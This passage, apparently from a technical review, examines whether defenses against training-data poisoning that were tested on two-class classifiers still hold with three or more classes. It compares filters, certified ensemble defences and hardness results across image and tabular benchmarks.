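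Early theoretical work also focused on two classes. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the first efficient algorithms for robust classification date from 2009. These algorithms find a single plane that separates the two classes, and they assume that the clean data spread equally in every direction and follow a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve.

Sever's main guarantee concerns gradients and doesn't depend on the number of classes. But when Diakonikolas and colleagues apply it to classification, they prove results for the hinge and logistic losses with two labels, +1 and −1. They assume that the features have limited spread and that not too many examples lie close to any one plane. An efficient algorithm can then find weights whose average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most about ε^(1/4), where ε is the fraction of data that is poisoned, ignoring constants and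 logarithmic factors. This bound is weak when ε is small, because ε has to fall to a sixteenth of its value for the bound to halve.

Steinhardt and colleagues used two classes for a more practical reason. When the attacker can influence the filter, the worst possible damage is very hard to calculate in general, but they found a manageable method for two-class support vector machines. The worst attack there needs at most four different examples, two from each class. These examples, the two class centroids and the model's weights make seven lists of numbers. The calculation depends only on how these lists relate to one another, and a 7-by-7 table can record those relationships.

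These researchers probably chose two-class experiments because the proofs covered two classes, though none of them say so. One reason to test the case a proof covers is that the experiment can also show how close the guarantee is to real performance.

### Do the methods extend to more classes?

Steinhardt and colleagues say in their introduction that their framework applies to multiclass problems, but their closing discussion lists multiclass classification among the extensions still to consider. These remarks can both be right. The framework's basic limit, L(θ) + ε·M(θ), depends on losses never being negative and on training minimizing total loss, and neither condition involves the number of classes. Koh and colleagues' attack on a model that classifies the ten digits also repeatedly finds the worst example the filter allows, so that step is practical with ten classes.

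Steinhardt and colleagues calculated limits only for two-class tasks, so there is no figure showing whether a ten-class limit would be low enough to be useful. The more important gap in practice is that their method for filters fitted to poisoned data would need a new derivation for more than two classes.

The ten-digit test gives better support to Koh and colleagues' remark that their ideas generalize, but only for the attack. Poisoned data nearly doubled the error despite a filter. The test didn't show that any of the filters worked well with ten classes.

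Diakonikolas and colleagues describe Sever as suitable for most common learning problems, including neural networks. Every model trained by gradient descent has gradients, so Sever can certainly run on a ten-class model. But their experiments included choices designed around two classes. They scored each class separately, and over all rounds together they removed a share of roughly

ε × (total examples) / (examples in the smaller class)

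from each class. This removes enough even if the attacker puts all the poison in the smaller class. With 3% poison and two equal classes, the share is 6%. If a developer applied the same rule to ten equal classes, using the smallest class in the formula, it would be 30%. A developer would probably want a different rule, and the Sever experiments can't show how well one would work. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest several directions for future work, including broader assumptions and stronger bounds, but more classes isn't among them.

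### Beta Poisoning in 2025

Two-class testing has continued. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, tested on two pairs of classes from ten-class datasets: the digits 4 and 6, and photographs of airplanes and ships. They chose a two-class task and these pairs to match earlier work on the same attack.

Beta Poisoning is an indiscriminate attack. The attacker blends several genuine images of one class, say 4s, and labels the result as the other class, 6. An optimization step adjusts the blend until it looks as typical of a 4 as possible. The poisoned images therefore form a tight group near the centroid of the 4s, where no flat boundary can separate them from the genuine 4s.

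Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four filters around this pattern:

- The proximity filter flags examples that are unusually close to their neighbours, the reverse of the usual nearest-neighbour score.
- The label-comparison filter finds the most common label among the nearest tenth of the dataset and among the nearest fifth, and flags the example if the two differ.
- The clustering filter looks at examples labelled 6, groups them by their distance from the centroid of the 4s, and flags the closest group.
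- The distance filter flags every example labelled 6 that lies within a fixed distance of that centroid.

The proximity and distance filters made no errors on either task, and the clustering filter made only a few, all on the photographs. The label-comparison filter caught nearly all the poison, but only 55% of the digits and 62% of the photographs it flagged were poison. The conditions were favourable because the poison rate was 20%, the researchers picked the settings that gave the highest accuracy, and the attacker didn't adapt to the filters.

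More classes could cause problems for all four filters. To use the clustering and distance filters, a defender has to know which class the poison imitates and which label it carries. There are two possible combinations with two classes and 90 with ten. The other two filters depend on the number of neighbours. The nearest tenth of a dataset is as large as a fifth of one class if there are two equal classes, and as large as a whole class if there are ten. Gulciftci and Gursoy also ran a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, where three of the filters were more than 99% accurate. They don't state how many of its 100 classes they used, so the test doesn't show whether the filters work as well with more than two.

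### A filter built for two classes

Severi and colleagues chose two classes because their task, detecting traffic from infected computers, has two. Their filter makes good use of this. The attacker wants harmful traffic to pass as harmless and can't change labels, so the poison must be among the examples labelled "benign". The defender can therefore trust all the malicious examples and search only the benign ones:

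1. Keep the few features that matter most to a simple decision tree. The tests kept 4 of about 1,100.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters using those features.
3. Train a model on the largest benign cluster and all the malicious examples.
4. Add the clusters on which this model has the lowest loss, and retrain.
5. Repeat step 4 until the training set contains 80% of the clusters.
6. Delete the remaining clusters, or overwrite their most important features with values from the accepted data.

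In the main tests, the final model combined many small decision trees. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 51% to 88% of the time, depending on the amount of poison. Deleting the remaining clusters reduced the success rate to at most 6.5%. With a stealthier trigger, 31% to 65% of the poison remained in the accepted data. After filtering, the F1 on test data was 86% to 97% for the decision trees but only 46% to 65% for a neural network.

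If there were ten classes and the defender didn't know the attacker's goal, the defender would have no whole class to trust, so step 3 would need a different starting point.

Severi and colleagues also tested two older filters that had worked in image classification, and both did poorly on their two-class data. In one test, 5% of the examples were poison. Of the 1,000 examples that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious, about 54 were poison, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Activation clustering never found the poison. The researchers attribute both failures to their small neural network, whose representations differ from those of large image networks, so the number of classes may not be the cause. They ruled out the backdoor detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS, which look for shortcuts between classes and need finer labels than "malicious" and "benign".

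In 2026, several studies tested filters on data without classes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested Sever and TRIM on regression, *TraceGuard* filters images with captions, and *Phantom Transfer* tests filters on text for language models. These papers are too few to show how common two-class tests still are. But they suggest that new research won't necessarily fill the gap, because researchers can move from two classes to data without class labels and never test Sever or the centroid filters on ten classes.

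## What changes with three or more classes

Many filters compare each example with others that have the same label, so the number of classes affects how much data each detector can learn from and what share of that data is poison.

### The poison's share of one class

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 clean examples in classes of equal size, and an attacker adds 250 poison examples under one label. Poison makes up 0.5% of the dataset however many classes there are, but its share of the target class grows with the number of classes. The last column applies if the defender removes the most suspicious 5% of every class and the suspicion score ranks all the poison first.

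| Classes | Clean examples per class | Poison share of the target class | Poison left after a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 33% | 213 |

With 100 classes, the cut leaves most of the poisoned examples in the training data and still discards 25 clean examples from each of the other 99 classes, 2,475 in total.

A larger share makes some kinds of detection easier. In this example, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures applies only if the average representations of the poison and the clean examples are at least about 25σ apart with two classes, 11σ with ten and 4σ with 100.

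Distance scores get worse with more classes, however, because the poison pulls the centroid further. With 100 classes, a clean example gets the same centroid score as the poison if it is on the opposite side of the clean average and only a third as far away from that average.

Poison can outnumber the clean examples in a class. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-100, which put 2,500 poisoned images in a class with at most 500 genuine ones. The genuine images are then the outliers, and the defender needs outside information to tell which group is the poison.

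An attacker can also spread the 250 examples over all 100 classes. Poison is then 0.5% of each class, and every detector has to find two or three poisoned examples among about 500.

### Trusted examples for every class

A defender can use a trusted sample to learn what a class should look like, but every class needs its own sample, and someone has to check each image in it. SCR uses 30 trusted images per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

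*SAGE* uses only two clean examples from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, plus two known poison examples. With this even spread, the filter wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers drew the clean examples without regard to class. Twenty random draws from ten equal classes miss at least one class about four times in five.

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poison images in every targeted attack on CIFAR-10, but only 126 of 250 in the one attack tested on Tiny ImageNet. SAGE still reduced that attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. EPIC removed about 40,000 images from the same dataset, including 87 of the poison images, but the success rate stayed at 30%. The Tiny ImageNet test also used a different network, so the number of classes may not explain SAGE's lower detection rate.

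Small classes also limit what a detector can estimate. Li, Miller and colleagues point out that a full description of how d features vary together requires at least d examples. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, but the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a defender has to simplify, for instance by assuming that the features vary independently within each cluster.

### Comparing classes with one another

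SCR takes advantage of having many classes by using the clean ones as a comparison for the poisoned one:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its representation of every image.
2. For each image, find the weighted average of the trusted images in its class that comes closest to it, and subtract that average. The remainder is the residual.
3. In each class, estimate whether a group of residuals shares a shift in one direction, as the images would if they all carried the same trigger.
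4. Find the median size of this shift across all classes, and the median deviation from it. Mark a class as suspect if its shift is more than ten such deviations above the median.
5. In suspect classes only, score each image by how far its residual lies along the shared direction. Use the trusted images to set the threshold.

On average, SCR caught at least 99.7% of the poison on each of the three datasets. It wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Without step 4, those rates rose to 47%, 56% and 63%, because every class has some accidental pattern that the detector can mistake for a shift.

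Step 4 can't work with two classes. The median then lies halfway between the two shifts, so each shift is one deviation away from it and neither can be more than ten deviations away. The step also relies on most classes being clean, since otherwise the median would reflect the poison. Yang and colleagues consider only attacks with a single target class and leave other attacks to future work.

Testing more classes creates more chances for a false alarm. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of clean classes, independently of one another, a defender would get at least one false alarm on 2% of clean datasets with two classes and 63% of those with 100. SCR's strict limit probably helps prevent false alarms, as SCR flagged no class in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

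A low overall false positive rate can hide a large loss in one class. In CIFAR-100, 0.4% of the dataset is about 200 images. If all the wrongly flagged images came from the target class, that class would lose about 200 of its 500 images. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on the target class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when the researchers removed exactly the poison. A drop of 3.6 points in one of 100 classes changes overall accuracy by less than 0.04 points, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy won't notice it.

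### More wrong labels to choose from

With k classes, a false label can be any of k − 1 classes. This makes random errors easier to correct. Suppose an example has ten neighbours that all belong to the same class, and six of them have false labels. With two classes, the wrong label wins the neighbours' vote by six to four. With ten classes and randomly chosen false labels, the six false votes usually scatter, and the correct label wins with four. An attacker can prevent the scattering by giving all six the same false label.

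Filters that compare pairs of classes have to make more comparisons. With ten classes, each example has nine slab scores, one for each of the other classes' centroids. A defender could flag the example if any score is too high. But if each score wrongly flags 1% of clean examples, the nine together could wrongly flag up to 9%.

The loss changes as well. A multiclass linear classifier has one list of weights per class and chooses the class with the highest total. The multiclass hinge loss is

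max(0, 1 − (s − r)),

where s is the total for the class on the label and r is the highest total among the other classes. Suppose a photograph of a cat has totals of 2 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". With the label "cat", its loss is 1 − (2 − 1.5) = 0.5. With the label "ship", it is 1 − (−1 − 2) = 4.

A training step on the mislabelled photograph raises the weights for "ship" in the direction of the photograph's features and lowers those for "cat". Once the total for "cat" falls below that for "dog", the next step lowers the weights for "dog" instead. A proof that a training method resists poison has to allow for a different update direction for each other class whose weights could be lowered, whereas with two classes there is only one other class.

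### Random label noise becomes hard at three classes

Researchers have also studied random classification noise, which looks easier to handle than poisoning because nobody chooses which labels to change. Each example of class i gets the label j with a fixed probability, and the correct label remains more likely than any particular wrong one. The goal is a classifier whose error is close to the lowest that any linear classifier can achieve.

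For two classes, an algorithm from 1998 does this in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do the same in general for three classes, even if it is given all the noise probabilities.

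A statistical query algorithm uses only averages over the data, such as the average of one feature among examples labelled "cat", and not the individual examples. Each average is accurate to within a set tolerance. Many standard methods work this way, including gradient descent on the average loss, where each gradient is an average. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a good classifier, so the obstacle is computation.

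The proof uses noise that makes one class look like a mixture of the others. These invented probabilities show how:

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Each class gets its own label more often than any other. But in a group that is half A and half B, 30% of the labels are A, 30% are B and 40% are C, the same as in a group that is all C, so the two groups can't be distinguished by label frequencies alone. This can't happen with two classes, because each class could only be confused with the other one, which has different label frequencies.

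An algorithm could still tell the groups apart if it could find regions that contain only A or only B. The proof prevents this by arranging the classes, roughly speaking, in thin alternating stripes along an unknown direction. Averages over the stripes of either class are almost the same as averages over an ordinary bell curve, so the labels seem unrelated to the features. To detect the pattern, the algorithm needs either extremely precise answers or a number of queries that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features. (No linear classifier could separate such stripes using the original features, so the proof adds powers and products of them as new features.)

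Some earlier methods for three or more classes correct for noise by inverting the table of probabilities. They fail on the table above, which has no inverse because its third row is the average of the first two.

With more classes, even a rough solution can be too hard to find efficiently. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues show that with 100 classes and only 1% noise, in some cases these algorithms can't efficiently do noticeably better than guessing, which is wrong 99% of the time.

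Filters may still work on ordinary three-class data, because the theorem allows any data distribution and real classes are unlikely to form alternating stripes. An efficient algorithm of another kind may also exist. Strong hardness results already apply to two classes when an adversary chooses which labels to change, so the theorem doesn't make two classes safe. It dates from 2025, so it can't explain why the earlier tests of RONI and Sever used two classes.

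### An efficient method for well-separated clusters

If the classes form well-separated clusters, efficient learning is possible even against an attacker. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, let the attacker inspect the whole clean dataset and replace a small fraction of it with anything. Their method combines rejection with ordinary training:

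1. Group the examples into clusters by their features, ignoring the labels, with a clustering algorithm that tolerates some arbitrary data.
2. Find the most common label in each cluster and remove every example with a different label.
3. Merge the clusters that have the same label.
4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining examples by minimizing the multiclass hinge loss.

The proof requires clean classes that are far apart relative to the width of their clusters. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of any cluster in any direction. For ten classes and a target error of 1%, the total for the correct class must exceed every other total by at least about 250σ, with the weights scaled to a length of at most 1. If the clusters follow log-concave distributions, such as the bell curve, about 60σ may be enough. The clusters also need to be similar in size.

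Under these conditions, the method tolerates a poison fraction of up to 1/(4096k²), where k is the number of classes. That is one example in 16,384 for two classes and one in 409,600 for ten. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, the guarantee covers up to three poison examples with two classes and none with ten.

The k² arises because each class holds about 1/k of the data, so the pull of its clean examples on the model is proportional to 1/k. The proof limits the pull of the poison to a multiple of √ε, where ε is the poison fraction. For the clean examples to outweigh the poison, √ε must be smaller than a constant divided by k, so ε must be smaller than a constant divided by k². Adhikari and Zeng leave open whether a better method could tolerate a fraction proportional to 1/k.

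Their figures are the limits of what has been proved, and the method might withstand much more poison in practice. But for now the guarantee is too weak for a developer to rely on with a dataset of ordinary size.

### Filters tested on three classes

Experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) trained a small network on the suspect data and sorted the examples by the probability the network gave to each one's label. They then removed every example below the point where this probability rose most steeply, retrained, and repeated the process. The filter needs no trusted data and no estimate of the poison fraction.

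The tests used four two-class and three three-class tasks with 10% poison. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and moved the poison to where it would do the most harm.

| Task | Classes | Poison missed | Clean examples removed | Accuracy without poison | With poison | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 2 | 13% | 1.6% | 99% | 86% | 97% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 3 | 8% | 2.4% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
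| Two kinds of clothing | 2 | 4% | 0% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Three kinds of clothing | 3 | 8% | 1.8% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Points on a plane | 3 | 34% | 0.6% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 34% | 2.6% | 96% | 89% | 92% |
| Spam | 2 | 55% | 3.1% | 88% | 81% | 84% |

The paper gives an average false negative rate of 0.02. Its estimates of the poison fraction are consistent only if that rate is a share of the whole dataset, which is why it looks much better than the third column. Poison made up a tenth of the data, so the filter missed about 22% of the poison on average.

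Adding a third class did not consistently make this filter worse, and the type of data mattered more than the number of classes. One of Paudice and colleagues' filters, based on the distance to trusted neighbours, did worse with three classes. The share of clean examples it discarded rose from about 7% to 14% on the digits and from 4% to 7% on the clothing. These comparisons are rough, because the three-class tasks used different images and three times as much training data.

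Müller and colleagues expect their filter to do worse when classes differ greatly in size. The network has to learn from the clean examples what label each poison example should have, and a small class has few clean examples.

### Filters tested on five classes

The mixture-model defence by Li, Miller and colleagues is designed for attacks that lower overall accuracy and may poison any number of classes. It works as follows:

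1. Describe each class as a mixture of clusters. Choose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit to the data and charges a penalty for every extra parameter.
2. For each cluster, calculate how the BIC would change if its examples moved to the clusters that fit them best, including clusters in other classes. Try this both with the original cluster deleted and with it kept for the examples that still fit it.
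3. Carry out the single change that improves the BIC most, and repeat until no change improves it.
4. Remove every example that has ended up in a class other than the one on its label.

An earlier version by the same group was built for two classes and assumed that the defender knew which was clean. The researchers tried it on spam data without that knowledge, alternating between the classes. With 6,000 poison emails labelled as spam, it caught 11% of the poison and removed 39% of the clean emails. A linear classifier trained on the remaining emails was 57% accurate, compared with 75% without a filter and 93% with the newer version.

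The multiclass tests used five classes from each of four datasets. The poison consisted of genuine examples from every class, distributed evenly among the other four with false labels. It made up 17% to 29% of the training data. The table shows the resulting accuracy of a linear classifier on the first two tasks and a ResNet on the others.

| Task | No attack | Attack, no filter | Mixture model | Neighbours' labels | Sever |
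|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News posts | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.2% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 67.5% | 78.1% |
| STL-10 photographs | 90.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 70.7% | 81.1% |

The mixture model brought accuracy to within about four percentage points of normal on every task. It removed 78% to 93% of the poison. It also removed less than 6% of the clean data on three of the tasks, but 16% on CIFAR-10.

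The filter based on neighbours' labels did best on the digits but made results worse on both photograph tasks, because it discarded nearly half the clean photographs. It did much the same when there was no poison.

These tests also provide some evidence on Sever with more than two classes. The researchers scored each class separately but removed the highest scorers from all classes together, so they didn't have to choose what share to remove from each class. They also gave Sever the true poison fraction. Sever helped on the digits, helped a little on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse than no filter on STL-10. The choice of model had a large effect. On the news posts, Sever raised accuracy from 59.1% to 84.0% with logistic regression, a much larger gain than with the support vector machine in the table.

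The attacker in these tests didn't know about the filters, and the poison consisted of genuine images and posts with false labels. Such poison suits the mixture model particularly well, because every poison example fits another class better than the one on its label.

### Votes among separately trained models

An ensemble that takes a vote among models trained on separate subsets of the data can offer guarantees for any number of classes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each example to a subset by a rule that depends only on that example, so inserting or removing one example changes at most one vote.

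If the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction can withstand about (a − b)/2 insertions or removals, because each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "cat". With two classes, the other 20 all vote "dog", and the prediction withstands about 5 insertions or removals. With ten classes, "dog" might get only 8 of those 20 votes, and the prediction then withstands about 11.

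More classes also leave fewer examples of each class in every subset. If CIFAR-10 is divided into 50 subsets, each model trains on about 100 images per class. With 100 classes and the same total number of images, each model would train on about ten per class.

| Data | Classes | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
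| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German road signs | 43 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 43 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With 50 models, results were better on the road signs than on CIFAR-10, even though the signs have four times as many classes. The individual models were more accurate on the signs, which seems to have mattered more than the number of classes.

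A defense can look stronger when it is tested on only two classes. Levine and Feizi tested a version of their method for attackers who can change only labels. On the digits 1 and 7, it guaranteed every correct prediction against changes to 5,952 of 13,007 labels, or 46%. On all ten digits, the best guarantee for half the test images was against changes to 645 of 60,000 labels, about 1%. The two-class test used a specialized form of the method, so the number of classes isn't the only difference between the tests.

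Later work has improved these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several subsets, which requires training more models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. With only two classes, this round would change nothing because the models would face the same choice again. The method raised the share of test images with a correct and guaranteed prediction by up to 4.8 percentage points on the digits, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the road signs.

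*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. It calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to move each model's vote to each other class. Suppose six of ten models vote "cat", two vote "dog" and two vote "ship". The older method guarantees the prediction against at most two changed labels. If moving any "cat" vote takes 20 changes, the attacker needs at least 40 to change the prediction.

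For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 models without it. The main results apply to idealized, infinitely wide neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also warn that an existing method for ordinary networks soon gives guarantees too loose to be useful, especially with several classes.

### Which two-class conclusions carry over

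Fitting a detector to untrusted data is even riskier with many classes, because the same number of poison examples can make up a larger share of one class. Coordinated poison also remains a danger, as Koh and colleagues' attack on all ten digits showed.

Conclusions about which filter works best are less dependable. In the five-class tests, the ranking changed between digits and photographs, and Sever's result changed with the model. A developer with ten classes can use the two-class results to decide which filters to try, but has to measure their detection rates again.

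Percentages from the two-class case need to be recalculated. A 5% cut or a 3% poison fraction means something different when the attacker can put all the poison into a class that holds 1% of the data. Methods that treat the other class as clean also need to be redesigned.

The 2026 tests of SCR and SAGE cover up to 200 classes, but only for backdoors and targeted attacks. For attacks on overall accuracy, a developer still has to rely mainly on the five-class results from 2022 and the guarantees for ensembles.
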